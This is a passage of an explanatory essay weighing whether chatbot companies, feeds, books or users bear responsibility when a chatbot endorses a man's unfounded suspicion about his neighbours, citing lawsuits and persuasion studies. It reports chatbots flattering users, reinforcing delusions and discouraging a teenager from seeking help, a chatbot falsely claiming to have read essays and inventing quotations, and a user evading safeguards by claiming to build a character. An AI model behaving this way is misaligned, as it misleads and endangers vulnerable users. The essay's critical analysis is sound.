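With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.9, this comes to about 93 per cent, so a careful user can learn from a mediocre source. But the man is frightened and inclined to accept whatever fits his fear. If he judges correctly only 30 per cent of the time, just 39 per cent of what he accepts will be true, compared with 60 per cent if he believed everything.

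If he treats the chatbot as an instrument instead, its agreement is still weak evidence, because it agrees with almost everyone, but its disagreement would be strong evidence against his suspicion. Suppose he thinks his suspicion is 20 per cent likely to be true, and knows that the chatbot agrees with 99 per cent of true suspicions like his and 90 per cent of false ones. Agreement should then raise his estimate only to about 22 per cent, while disagreement should lower it to about 2 per cent.

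He can't read replies this way without knowing roughly how often the chatbot agrees with people who are wrong. Iizuka points out that users can test a chatbot with slightly different prompts and share what they find. The man could describe the same events from the neighbours' side and see whether the chatbot agrees with that version too, but few people with a pressing fear will do this.

### Making believe that someone answered

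Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, suggests that users typically make believe that somebody is speaking to them. He adapts Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe, in which real objects serve as props that guide what people imagine. An object can be a prop even if nobody made it for that purpose. An actor playing Brutus could stab Caesar with a banana, and the audience would know to imagine a dagger. Mallory thinks text that nobody meant can likewise serve as a prop in an imaginary conversation.

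Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s that imitated a therapist, largely by turning users' statements into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet she asked him to leave the room while she used it. Weizenbaum took such reactions as signs of delusion. Mallory doubts this, because someone who really believed she had met a new form of life would presumably have worried about switching it off at night. He thinks she was more likely playing along and wanted some privacy.

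But the man really wants to know whether there is a camera in the van. Mallory can allow for this, because people also use make-believe to find things out. If someone tells you that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, you imagine a boot and learn where a real town is. Mallory thinks we do something similar when we ask Apple's assistant Siri what time a film starts, or even when we use a calculator. As *Chatbot apologies* (2025) points out, users don't have to be aware that they are pretending. So the man could sincerely want the facts and still be making believe that someone is giving them to him.

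Williams and Bayne object that this puts chatbots on a level with calculators, when a chatbot is closer to being a speaker. The man's problem is more practical. "Your suspicion makes sense" was valuable to him only if someone had considered his reasons and found them good, so very little remains without a speaker. The film time is still useful without one because it came from a listing. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), discussing a similar theory by the philosopher Quentin Ruyant, notes that the same words can be correct in the game, false about the world and still have an effect. The reply the man received may be correct in the game, as just what a sympathetic character would say.

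It is also hard to tell who is making believe. In *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, Peters (2026) distinguishes ten attitudes that could lead someone to say a chatbot is conscious, from marketing pretence to bizarre delusion. People who only imagine that it is conscious don't rely on that idea when making plans. By this test, the man may well be only imagining that someone is speaking to him, since he would close the tab without apologising. But he isn't only imagining the camera if he has started to cover his windows. Peters cites surveys in which most participants said that ChatGPT was conscious, but warns that some people may say so only because it seems the expected answer.

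Some users are certainly not making believe. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) discusses Allan Brooks, who sincerely believed a ChatGPT character called Lawrence even though their exchanges followed familiar science-fiction plots. The paper suggests that these plots helped make Lawrence's claims credible. When Brooks challenged it, the chatbot agreed that "a lot of what we built was simulated". Mallory accepts that some users are deluded and claims only that this isn't the norm. That gives the company a limited defence, because its chatbot may send the same sentence to users who are making believe and to users who sincerely believe it.

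### Selling something that seems to speak

If there is no speaker, nobody lied to the man or carelessly assured him that something was true. At first this seems to reduce what the company owes him. Product liability law requires a thermometer maker to sell one that works, but the maker doesn't have to justify each reading to the person using it. The duty to object would also disappear, since it applies to people who take part in conversations.

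Unlike a thermometer, a chatbot looks like an informant. Stone and Stojnić give the example of the writer Amanda Guinzburg, who asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. When she asked how it would know which were strongest, it said it would read them as an editor would. It never retrieved the essays, but it called one of them "stunning", and later assured her that it had read every word and quoted lines she hadn't written. Stone and Stojnić point out that "stunning" normally expresses the judgement of someone who knows the work. They think ChatGPT seems designed to encourage the ELIZA effect, people's tendency to credit a program that uses ordinary language with far more ability than it has.

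"Your suspicion makes sense" misleads in a similar way, because it implies that someone has weighed the man's evidence. If chatbots say nothing, that implication is always false, even when the neighbours really are spying. The argument meant to excuse the company therefore supports a different charge, that it built and sold something that only seems to give an opinion.

The man knew he was using a program, just as Weizenbaum's secretary knew that she was, but this didn't tell him that the chatbot agrees with nearly everyone. His knowledge is therefore a weak basis for the company to claim that it deceived nobody. The company could better defend much of what chatbots do, such as giving film times or translations. Conversation is a convenient way to ask for these, and imagining a speaker does no harm because the user can check or use the result without it. The charge of misleading design is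 strongest for agreement, praise and reassurance, which are worth little unless somebody has made a judgement.

Companies sometimes make conflicting claims about their chatbots. Peters notes that the makers of Replika, a companion chatbot, advertise it as an empathetic friend that "cares", but state elsewhere on their website that it isn't sentient. Peters calls this strategic pretence. A company would be doing much the same if it sold the man an assistant that answers his questions and, when he complained, told him that nobody had answered.

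Sparrow and Flenady's argument leaves such a company with an awkward choice. It can vouch for its chatbot as a source of answers and take on responsibility for their quality, much as it would on the speaker view. Or it can refuse to vouch, in which case users have no reason to believe the answers and the company should tell them so. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) proposes that AI systems should assert or deny a claim only when they can show grounds that others can check and contest, and should otherwise return "Undetermined", which is the answer the man with the curtain and the van would have received.

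Neither the book nor the video site is open to the same charge, because on this view only the chatbot seems to have a speaker when it has none. The book seems to have a speaker and does have one, its author. The site's list of recommendations doesn't seem to have a speaker, and real people made the clips on the site. But the company would wrong the man as one of its customers, and it would wrong a user with better evidence in the same way, so he would have no special complaint about what the chatbot told him.

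## The view that control and foresight decide, whatever the channel

The man has now smashed his neighbours' window. People who hold the control view think a company is to blame for that if it could have foreseen harm of this kind and failed to take reasonable steps against it. They think it makes no difference in itself whether the company runs a chatbot, runs a feed or publishes books. So they think we can decide who is to blame without settling whether anyone told the man his suspicion made sense.

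### Why the channel might not matter

A doctor who tells a patient what dose to take has the same duty to get it right whether she phones or writes, and it would be strange if she could reduce that duty by choosing a letter.

Defenders of the control view say we expect more of people who talk with us because they usually know more about us than people who write for the public, and can do more to correct a mistake. The man's friend can see that he hasn't slept, and if he takes her remark too seriously, she can add that vans park on every street. The book's author can do neither. On this view, the conversation itself adds nothing to what we expect of the friend.

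We can test this by separating the advantages from the conversation. Suppose a stranger at a bus stop hears the man's story and says "makes sense". The stranger has replied to him, but knows almost nothing about him and will never see him again. The video company has never spoken to him, but it has a record that he watched 200 clips about hidden cameras, most of them after two in the morning, and searched for ways to disable one. If he smashes the window that night, the company seems more to blame than the stranger.

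We already judge other work this way. In Upworthy Science's *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?*, the philosopher Heather Douglas argues that scientists are responsible for the readily foreseeable uses of their work as well as the intended ones. Scientists usually publish in journals, for readers they have never met.

### Why less control over the words can mean more responsibility

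Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026), in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, apply a test of this kind to chatbots. One of their cases is a man who tried to break into Queen Elizabeth's room to assassinate her after his AI companion had encouraged the plan. Because they regard chatbots as fictional characters, they compare them with novels and video games.

Voinea and colleagues use a deliberately minimal test: everyone has a duty of care to avoid acts and omissions that a reasonably prudent person could foresee would contribute to harm. Makers who could have anticipated a harm and reduced the risk, but didn't, are therefore to blame for it, even if they never intended it and couldn't have identified the victim. The duty is *pro tanto*, so other considerations can outweigh it. Voinea and colleagues draw on the philosopher Marcus Arvan, who asks in *(When) Are Authors Culpable for Causing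 Harm?* (2023) whether authors can be culpable even when readers misuse their ideas.

They compare novels, games and chatbots in four respects: how much the maker controls the content, whether the content changes in response to the user, how active the user is, and whether the experience comes in episodes or can go on indefinitely. A novelist decides every word. Game developers set rules within which players make choices. A chatbot company sets the chatbot's personality and puts some topics off limits, but much of what the chatbot produces depends on what each user types.

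So makers lose control over the content as fiction becomes more interactive. Voinea and colleagues don't think this makes chatbot companies the least responsible of the three, because their test is about control over harm. Goethe chose every word of *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, while nobody at the company chose "Your suspicion makes sense," but his control over harm was limited. After the novel came out in 1774, people reported suicides among young men who seemed to identify with its hero. Goethe could have published a revised edition or advised people how to read the book, but he couldn't alter the copies they already had or see which readers were in danger.

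Game developers can do more. Riot Games built a system that detects abusive behaviour in *League of Legends* and intervenes automatically. A chatbot company can go further, since it can scan conversations as they happen and change the model for every user at once. When the makers of Replika noticed that their chatbots were sexually harassing users, they cut back their capacity for erotic role play.

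Voinea and colleagues also argue that companies can't shift the blame to users who confuse the fiction with reality, because the design encourages the confusion. A companion chatbot that writes "I missed you so much when you didn't write yesterday" draws on users' habits with friends, and its chat window looks like the one they use to message those friends. Voinea and colleagues call such fiction "leaky."

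Some evidence suggests that companies have the control this argument needs. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, cites a child-safety benchmark that scores how well models avoid emotional grooming and manipulation. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 8 per cent and its later GPT-5.2 scored 90 per cent, while Grok 4, from another company, scored zero. Hilbert infers that the failures reflect commercial choices rather than technical limits. But the next OpenAI model on the list, GPT-5.4, scored only 77 per cent. If OpenAI didn't intend that drop, it has real but imperfect control and needs to keep testing after each change.

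Foresight is harder to establish. Voinea and colleagues admit that monitoring tools handle sarcasm, idiom and context poorly, and "Why do they park there every night?" contains nothing that would obviously trigger one. They reply that a company need only foresee a category of harm. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07 per cent of its weekly users send messages showing possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hilbert calculates is about 630,000 people a week. These signs are not diagnoses, and the man may be well. Still, a company with that estimate can foresee that some users will bring it unfounded suspicions.

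### Adding the feed to the comparison

Voinea and colleagues mention social media only in passing, as another product that companies designed to hold people's attention. The first four rows of the table below summarize their four comparisons. The last two cover what the maker knows and can do while people are using the product, which they discuss separately.

| | Novel | Video game | Chatbot | Recommender feed (this reference's own extension) |
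|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over content | Author chooses every word, but can't change copies already sold | Developer sets the rules and can update them | Company shapes replies and can update the model, but doesn't choose each sentence | Company selects, ranks and removes posts that other people made |
| Response to the user | None: every reader gets the same text | Partial: some elements vary with play | High: each reply depends on the conversation | High in the selection, none within a post |
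| What the user does | Reads and interprets | Acts within the rules | Helps to create the exchange | Watches, skips, searches and reacts |
| Natural stopping points | Chapter ends and the last page | Levels in many games, few in online worlds | Few: available at any hour, though it waits for a message | Few: a clip ends, but another follows |
| Knowledge of the individual | Almost none | Mainly patterns of play | What the user writes, plus any stored memory | A record of behaviour, sometimes over years |
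| Power to intervene during use | None | Automatic penalties and updates | Can change the next reply or end the chat | Can change the next item or add a warning |

The company behind a video feed knows about as much about the individual user as a chatbot company does, though it knows different things. The man told the chatbot what he suspected and why, whereas the video company has to infer it. But he may describe himself to a chatbot as merely curious, while his viewing record shows what he watches at two in the morning. The companies are also about equally able to intervene. The chatbot company can train its model to question his evidence in the next reply, and the video company can show him a sceptical clip next.

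Feeds may even offer fewer stopping points than chatbots. A chatbot replies and then waits for the user to type something, but a video site can start the next clip before the user has decided whether to keep watching.

Only the chatbot company's system composes the content. On the control view, this matters only to the extent that it gives the company more power to prevent harm. A chatbot can raise a doubt that fits the curtain and the van, while the video company depends on somebody having made a suitable clip. That advantage is real, but it is small on a site with many clips about people who wrongly thought they were being watched.

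Foresight of general categories of harm doesn't separate feeds from chatbots either. Hilbert, who has given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms, cites a meta-analysis of 151 audits that found about 8 to 10 per cent of algorithmic recommendations potentially harmful. We can't use this figure to compare how harmful feeds and ChatGPT are, because it covers recommendations, whereas OpenAI's estimate covers users. But it does suggest that feed companies, like chatbot companies, can't claim such harm was unforeseeable.

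Suppose both companies knew that the man was becoming convinced, and either could have steered him towards a more sober explanation with the same effort, but neither did. On the control view, they are equally to blame. If he had used a chatbot only once, with no stored memory, after months on the video site, the video company could be more to blame.

### One reply and a way of replying

An utterance is produced on one occasion, like the sentence "Your suspicion makes sense" on the man's screen. A policy is a settled way of responding to anyone who sends a given message. Training gives a model a policy because it sets the probability of each reply to each possible message, for all users at once.

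Hilbert explains the difference with dice. The maker of a one-sided die knows how it will land, while the maker of a fair six-sided die chooses the probabilities but not any particular roll. A language model is like a die with an astronomical number of sides, and the company is responsible for the probabilities it built in and the kinds of harm it could foresee from them.

Large numbers make rare results predictable. Suppose five sixes in a row cause an injury. A customer who rolls a die five times runs a risk of 1 in 7,776, which is easy to ignore. A maker with a million such customers should expect about 129 injuries. It can foresee these injuries without knowing who will be hurt.

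Anthropic uses the same reasoning in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), its instructions to its chatbot Claude. The document describes Claude's decisions as "more like policies than individual choices", because many people with different needs send it messages. Anthropic suggests imagining that 1,000 users have sent the same message. If they ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed, most are probably curious or want to stay safe, so Claude should tell them which ones not to mix. Other requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million means harm.

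Suppose 1,000 people send the man's exact message about the curtain and the van, and neighbours really are spying on 200 of them. The model can't tell which 200 from identical messages. If it agrees 95 per cent of the time, it will encourage about 190 people who are right and 760 who are wrong. If it asks what else they have noticed, their replies will differ. Someone may mention a hole in the wall, while most will probably have only the van to report, so the model can answer them differently.

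A chatbot resembles a medium in that its company, like a book's author, decides in advance what to offer many people it will never meet. The author has to offer them all the same text, whereas the chatbot company can prepare for both the man with a hole in his wall and the man with only a van outside. A feed company can also prepare for different users, by showing more sceptical clips to people who have watched many alarming ones. Defenders of the control view can therefore treat chatbots, feeds and books as differing only in how finely their makers can adjust what people receive.

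### What the company owes the man himself

The man, however, received a sentence about his own neighbours. Suppose it did no harm because he felt surer for only an hour, then saw someone unload a sofa from the van and forgot about it. On the control view, the company may have taken a risk that it should have reduced, but it took the same risk with everyone who sent such a message. If his friend had told him that his suspicion made sense, he could still ask her why she thought so.

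*What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) raises a related worry about emotional support. It describes care as involving responsibility, reciprocity and the possibility of repair, and argues that chatbots can't be meaningfully responsible for their advice. When the advice goes wrong, the user tends to get the blame and becomes what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

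A friend who has misled the man can tell him the next day that she spoke too soon. Defenders of the control view can explain why a company should do something similar. It can foresee that he still relies on the chatbot's reply, and it can reach him by having the chatbot raise the subject again, so a prudent company would correct the mistake. A video company could likewise write to people who watched a clip it later removed.

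But this treats the correction as a way to prevent further harm. Once he has seen the sofa, no further harm can be prevented, so the company has no reason, on the control view, to explain itself to him. Many people would think the friend still owed him an explanation. So foresight and control may determine who is to blame for the window, but not whom he can ask to justify or withdraw the sentence.

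The control view accounts better for the complaint of the neighbour whose window he broke. The chatbot never addressed her, so a speaker's duties to a listener give her no complaint of her own. But a prudent company can foresee that someone convinced that his neighbours are spying on him may act against them. On the control view, her complaint is at least as good as his.

### The price of foresight

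Companies gain some of their foresight by watching what users do, and Voinea and colleagues hold that monitoring creates an obligation to act on what it reveals. Under their test, a company can't avoid responsibility by choosing not to look, because the standard is what a prudent company could have foreseen. But this pressures companies to read things that people thought were private.

The Tumbler Ridge shooting shows how monitoring can lead to a duty. In June 2025, OpenAI's systems detected an 18-year-old's account while scanning for misuse (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). The company banned the account but didn't tell the police. In February 2026, the account's owner killed her mother and stepbrother at home and then five children and a teacher at a school in the Canadian town, DW reported. Victims' families allege that OpenAI's investigators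 saw a credible threat and recommended alerting the police, but that the company's global affairs team overruled them (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police, DW also reported. In September 2026, the company asked a US court to dismiss the lawsuits (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026).

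If the allegations are true, the complaint against OpenAI is strong largely because its staff had looked at the shooter's first account. But OpenAI's control was limited, since the shooter opened a second account that the company says it discovered only after the attack.

Monitoring can also harm people who pose no danger. In *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* (Kitson, 2026), Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, says that current technology can't reliably tell a novelist plotting a fictional murder from someone planning a real one. Barez thinks that a credible threat shows up only in patterns across several sessions, so detecting one means storing and comparing more of what people write. The law professor Chinmayi Sharma warns that biased tools could flag members of minority groups more often. People might also stop confiding in chatbots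 if they feared that the authorities would hear about it. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users have already sued OpenAI, claiming that it misled them about their privacy while outside contractors reviewed millions of chats.

The man has a particular reason to mind if the company has someone read his messages. He already thinks people are watching him, and a review prompted by that belief would make it true.

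But much of what the control view requires doesn't depend on reading his messages. A company can find out that its model agrees with nearly every suspicion by testing it on invented users. The model has to process his message to reply at all, so training it to ask what else he has noticed reveals nothing more to the company's staff. A video company already uses his viewing record to choose the next clip, and could use the same record to choose a more sceptical one. The privacy objection is much stronger against having employees read his conversations or report him to the police. To justify that, a company would need reliable signs of serious danger, and a curtain, a van and a worried question are nowhere near enough.

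## The view that the user who asks is responsible

People who hold the user responsible argue that the other positions give too little weight to the person who made most of the decisions. The man chose to discuss his neighbours with the chatbot, and he described the curtain and the van but mentioned nothing that counted against his suspicions. He believed the answer and broke the window, when he could have asked for other explanations or waited a day before doing anything.

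The video site gave him less choice than the chatbot did. He may have opened the site to watch football and found a clip about hidden cameras at the top of the page. He couldn't see which clips the site had ranked lower, and he couldn't question the people who made them. With the chatbot, he could have typed "What else could explain this?" in five seconds.

The user view reverses the speaker view's ranking. On this view, viewers of a feed are the least responsible for what they come to believe, because software picks the subject. Readers of a book pick the subject, but the author supplies the premises. Chatbot users are the most responsible, because they pick the subject, supply the premises and can change direction. This ranking is somewhat oversimplified, since viewers also search for clips and chatbots bring up things that users never mentioned. If chatbots often lead these conversations,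 the case for the ranking is much weaker.

Supplying the premises doesn't make a user responsible for every mistake that follows. If a client gives his accountant the wrong figure for his rent, the resulting mistake in his tax return is the client's. But if he asks whether he can deduct the rent and the accountant wrongly says yes, the mistake is the accountant's. The man who asked the chatbot had his facts right, since the curtain did move and the van was there. He was wrong about what they meant, which is what he had asked the chatbot.

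### Scanlon's argument from autonomy

In "A Theory of Freedom of Expression" (1972), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon asked why a state that may punish other harmful acts should tolerate harmful speech. He argued that a legal restriction on speech can't be justified, even in part, by the harm people suffer in coming to hold false beliefs, or by the harm they do because the speech convinced them that an act was worth doing. He called this the Millian Principle, after John Stuart Mill.

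Scanlon starts from the premise that a government is legitimate only if citizens can accept its authority and still regard themselves as equal, autonomous and rational. An autonomous person, in his sense, decides for herself what to believe and how to weigh competing reasons for acting. She can accept that the state will punish her for breaking the law, but she can't let it keep arguments from her because they might persuade her, since she could then no longer judge for herself whether her beliefs are right or whether a law deserves obedience.

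The principle covers speech that gives people reasons to act, but not speech that gives them the means. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Scanlon's "A Theory of Freedom of Expression"* apply this distinction to a bank robber. Arguing that she should rob a certain bank gives her reasons, while telling her the safe's combination gives her the means. A remark about the bank's lax security is harder to classify.

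Chatbots provide both reasons and means. "Your suspicion makes sense" gives the man a reason, or at least seems to, whereas instructions for disabling a neighbour's camera would give him means. The distinction could matter in a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a widow says that ChatGPT helped the attacker plan it, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If that help consisted of means, Scanlon's principle doesn't cover it. OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the attacker planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

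Even where the principle applies, it limits only what governments may do. If the man's friend carelessly convinces him that his neighbours are watching him, the state may have no right to punish her, but he can still reproach her. His responsibility for the window also doesn't rule out anyone else's, since we can fully blame a robber and also blame the person who talked her into the robbery.

Scanlon (2011), in *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?*, later called his own appeal to autonomy a mistake and asked his colleagues to stop using the word, which he thinks they apply to too many different things. He now finds his old premise, that listeners are responsible for their own beliefs, "implausibly broad", since it would count against laws on false advertising as well as political censorship. He still thinks a government may not restrict political speech for fear that citizens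 will form false beliefs, but his reason is now that this power would threaten people's important interest in making up their own minds about politics. A law against false advertising may threaten no such interest and could even help people to decide.

In 1972, Scanlon's argument started from the premise that listeners are responsible for what they come to believe. By 2011, this was at most a conclusion, to be reached by asking which rules best serve people as speakers and listeners. A company that follows the later Scanlon has to show that its users are better off if they are responsible for their beliefs, and can't just appeal to their autonomy. This is plausible for questions about an election, because the alternative may be officials deciding what chatbots can say about it. It is much less plausible for the man, since automatic agreement made it harder for him to judge his own evidence.

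The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2026) draws on Scanlon's 1972 article in a paper about tolerance, though he notes that Scanlon has mostly disowned it.

### The right to hear an answer

American lawyers now make a related argument about chatbots. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, argues that the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech covers many chatbot replies even if no human wrote them, partly because the guarantee also protects people who want to receive information. A government that blocked the answers would wrong people such as Lyons's examples of a patient asking about a diagnosis, a tenant asking about her rights and a student puzzling over a philosophical question.

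*The Listener's First Amendment* (Dobson Santiago, 2026) supports this view with the case of Blackie the Talking Cat. A US appeals court refused to hear a free-speech claim on Blackie's behalf because a cat isn't a person, but it didn't consider whether people who wanted to listen to Blackie also had a claim. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court had already sided with people who wanted to receive communist propaganda from abroad, although the foreign governments that sent it may have had no rights to assert.

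Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI, used this argument when the mother of Sewell Setzer III sued it. Setzer, who was 14, had killed himself after months of intimate exchanges with one of the company's chatbots. The company said that its users had a right to receive what the chatbot produced. The case settled in January 2026. The company had asserted this right on its users' behalf, whereas in *Lamont* the people who wanted the mail asserted it themselves.

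The argument is a good one against censorship. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025), warns that without such protection a government could require chatbots to recognise only two genders. But a right to ask doesn't make the asker responsible for the answer. A patient has a right to consult a doctor, and the fact that she asked doesn't excuse a careless reply. The listener's interest may even count against the company, since the man wanted an accurate answer. Lyons cites a 1976 ruling in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on advertising prescription drug prices, and describes it as protecting the public's right to accurate prices.

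In *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* (2026), Lyons accepts that companies can be liable, for example for defamation. But he thinks the Setzer claim would probably have failed, because the harm it alleged came entirely from the chatbot's words.

### OpenAI's answer to the Raine family

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and steered him away from help. In November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It argued that, if anything could be called a cause, his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" had at least contributed (NBC News, *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, 2025).

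OpenAI pointed out that its terms of use require users under 18 to have a parent's consent, and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. Under the same terms, people use the chatbot at their "sole risk". According to Claims Journal (2025), the company's lawyers also said that ChatGPT had directed the user to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times", and that he had told it about years of suicidal thoughts and about people who ignored his cries for help.

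His parents say he could easily get past the warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as building a character. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that their son had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". According to OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the complaint quoted selected parts of chats that need more context.

OpenAI's point about his history concerns causation. If he would have died anyway, ChatGPT didn't cause his death, however badly the company designed it. But if he told the chatbot about that history, as OpenAI says, the conversation contained a reason for unusual care.

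The appeal to the terms of use is weaker as a moral argument. Companies ask for a parent's consent because teenagers can't always judge risks, so ignoring the rule doesn't make a teenager responsible for the risk. People in despair are also the least able to follow a rule against using a chatbot for self-harm. And a company that forbids a use can hardly call it unforeseeable, although lawyers often list alternative arguments without meaning all of them.

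Deceiving a chatbot is a better reason to shift some of the responsibility to the user than merely asking it something. A pharmacist is less to blame if a customer lied to her than if she never asked what the drug was for. How much less depends on whether a careful pharmacist would have believed the lie, given everything else the customer had told her.

The referrals are evidence that OpenAI took some care, but their number can't show that it took enough. If a friend had urged him 100 times to get help but had also advised him not to tell his parents how he felt, she couldn't defend that advice by pointing to the 100 times. The family alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from telling them, so the rest of the conversation matters as much as the number of referrals.

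### Minors and people in crisis

Scanlon's 1972 argument concerned autonomous people, and the MIT notes raise the question of what it implies for children. American law gives minors some rights as listeners. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on selling violent video games to children, and Branum compares chatbots to such games. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for families suing Character.AI, finds it repugnant that a minor could have a constitutional right to be groomed by "a mechanistic predator".

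Both views can be partly right, because a person can have a right to hear something without being responsible for its effect on them. We let teenagers read disturbing books partly to help them learn to weigh what they read, which they can't yet do as well as adults. A 16-year-old can answer for lying to his parents, but it is much harder to hold him responsible for trusting a chatbot that keeps agreeing with him when he is at his lowest.

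Adults can also temporarily lose the ability to weigh reasons. A Californian with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions he had shared with it, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes twelve cases whose allegations include reinforcing delusional beliefs. If such allegations are true, the view that the user is responsible fails for people who couldn't assess what they were reading at the time. It doesn't fail for everyone with a diagnosis, many of whom would object to a rule that treated them like children.

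Another lawsuit resembles the man's case. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports the allegation that ChatGPT validated the belief of Soelberg, a former technology worker, that his mother, Suzanne Adams, was spying on him. Soelberg killed her and then himself. Even if he was fully responsible for asking and for believing the replies, Adams had asked nothing and had no chance to request the other side. She wasn't using ChatGPT, so a clause about using it at one's own risk can't apply to her.

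### Asking for one side and getting it unasked

For adults who are well, responsibility depends a lot on whether they know what kind of answer they are getting. Suppose a fair review of the man's situation would find three signs that his neighbours are watching him and nine that they aren't. If he asks for the strongest case that they are, he gets the three and knows that the chatbot has left out the rest. Lawyers and debaters often ask for one-sided cases. If he then forgets that there is another side, that is mainly his own fault.

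But suppose he asks what to make of the curtain and the van, and gets the same three signs. He will reasonably conclude that there was little to say on the other side. He chose the subject in both cases, but he chose the slant only in the first.

"Your suspicion makes sense" is worse still, because it doesn't give the man even three reasons to weigh. Scanlon's autonomous listener judges reasons for herself, but he can only decide whether to trust the chatbot's verdict.

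The chatbot's agreement gives him less reason to ask for the other side, because people usually seek a second opinion when they doubt the first. If he does ask "Or is it just a delivery van?", a sycophantic model may agree with that too.

A user who has only heard that chatbots sometimes flatter can't tell whether a particular reply is flattery, whereas readers of a party's manifesto can see from the name on the cover that its case will be one-sided. This weakens an answer that a defender of the view might give, that everyone has heard that chatbots flatter. The defender has a stronger case when a user tells a chatbot to take his side whatever he says, or when he wanted comfort all along and avoided asking anything that might spoil it.

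### What protection costs other users

Defenders of the user view can accept much of this and still object to making companies responsible. A chatbot that treats everyone as if they were in danger would be worse for most of its users. The law professor Eugene Volokh, also quoted by Bloomberg Law, points out that *Romeo and Juliet* portrays teenage suicide romantically. He doesn't think a jury should decide whether that portrayal was reasonable, or that writers should have to worry about harm involving "a tiny fraction of the audience".

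Doubting a user's account can do serious harm. A woman whose former partner is following her needs practical help, and a chatbot that tells her many vans park in ordinary streets could persuade her to ignore the danger. Novelists and nurses have good reasons to ask about grim subjects and may not want to explain themselves each time. In their lawsuit, the Raines criticise OpenAI for allegedly instructing its model to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users to clarify what they intended, but most users do have good intentions.

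This objection is much stronger against refusing whole subjects, which takes something away from everyone who asks about them, than against training a model not to agree automatically. The woman loses little if the chatbot gives her safety advice and also asks what she has seen, because her answer will probably support her. Anyone who wants only one side can still ask for it.

Some protections can also be limited to the people who need them. After the Raines sued, OpenAI announced controls that let parents restrict how their teenagers use ChatGPT and receive alerts if a teenager may be in distress, according to Claims Journal. Adults can keep the chatbot they had if the company can tell who is a teenager. To do that, it may need to know more about adults too.

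## Whether conversation changes beliefs more than feeds or fixed text

People who want special rules for chatbots often assume that a chatbot changes minds more than a book or a feed does. The control view relies on this assumption most, because a company with an unusually persuasive product can foresee more harm from it. The speaker view could hold without it, since a careless assurance can wrong the man even if he doesn't believe it. But families have gone to court over harm, and a speaker does little harm if nobody believes it.

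### A conversation against a 200-word message

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest direct comparison of conversation and fixed text. The researchers recruited 76,977 UK adults and instructed 19 language models to argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked to a model for nine minutes on average, and then rated their agreement again. Some participants read a 200-word argument by OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 instead of talking to a model.

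In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations with a chatbot were more persuasive than fixed messages. A message from GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points towards its position, compared with a control group, and a conversation moved them 2.9 points further. For GPT-4.5, the message moved them 6.9 points and the conversation another 3.6. With both models, the message had about two-thirds of the conversation's effect.

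A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. That range is for the whole effect of the conversation, and the extra 2.9 points may have faded faster or slower than the rest.

The researchers also gave some models information about the participants, such as their original opinion and their reasons for it, and in some versions their age, education and party. This added only 0.43 points on average. The models without this information still responded to whatever participants typed, so the comparison measured only the effect of having the information beforehand. The result gives little support to the fear that a company could use a stored profile to find the man's weak spots, and it leaves open how much the replies themselves contribute.

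The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. Its average effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. But it also made the most persuasive models less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed this instruction, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the other instructions. The errors were probably a by-product, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive. A company that trains its chatbot to be persuasive could therefore make it less truthful without intending to, but these results make that risk foreseeable.

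### Whether the answering or the facts do the work

Most people can read 200 words in about a minute. Participants who had a conversation spent much longer on the subject and probably saw more evidence, so the extra points may have little to do with getting replies to what they said.

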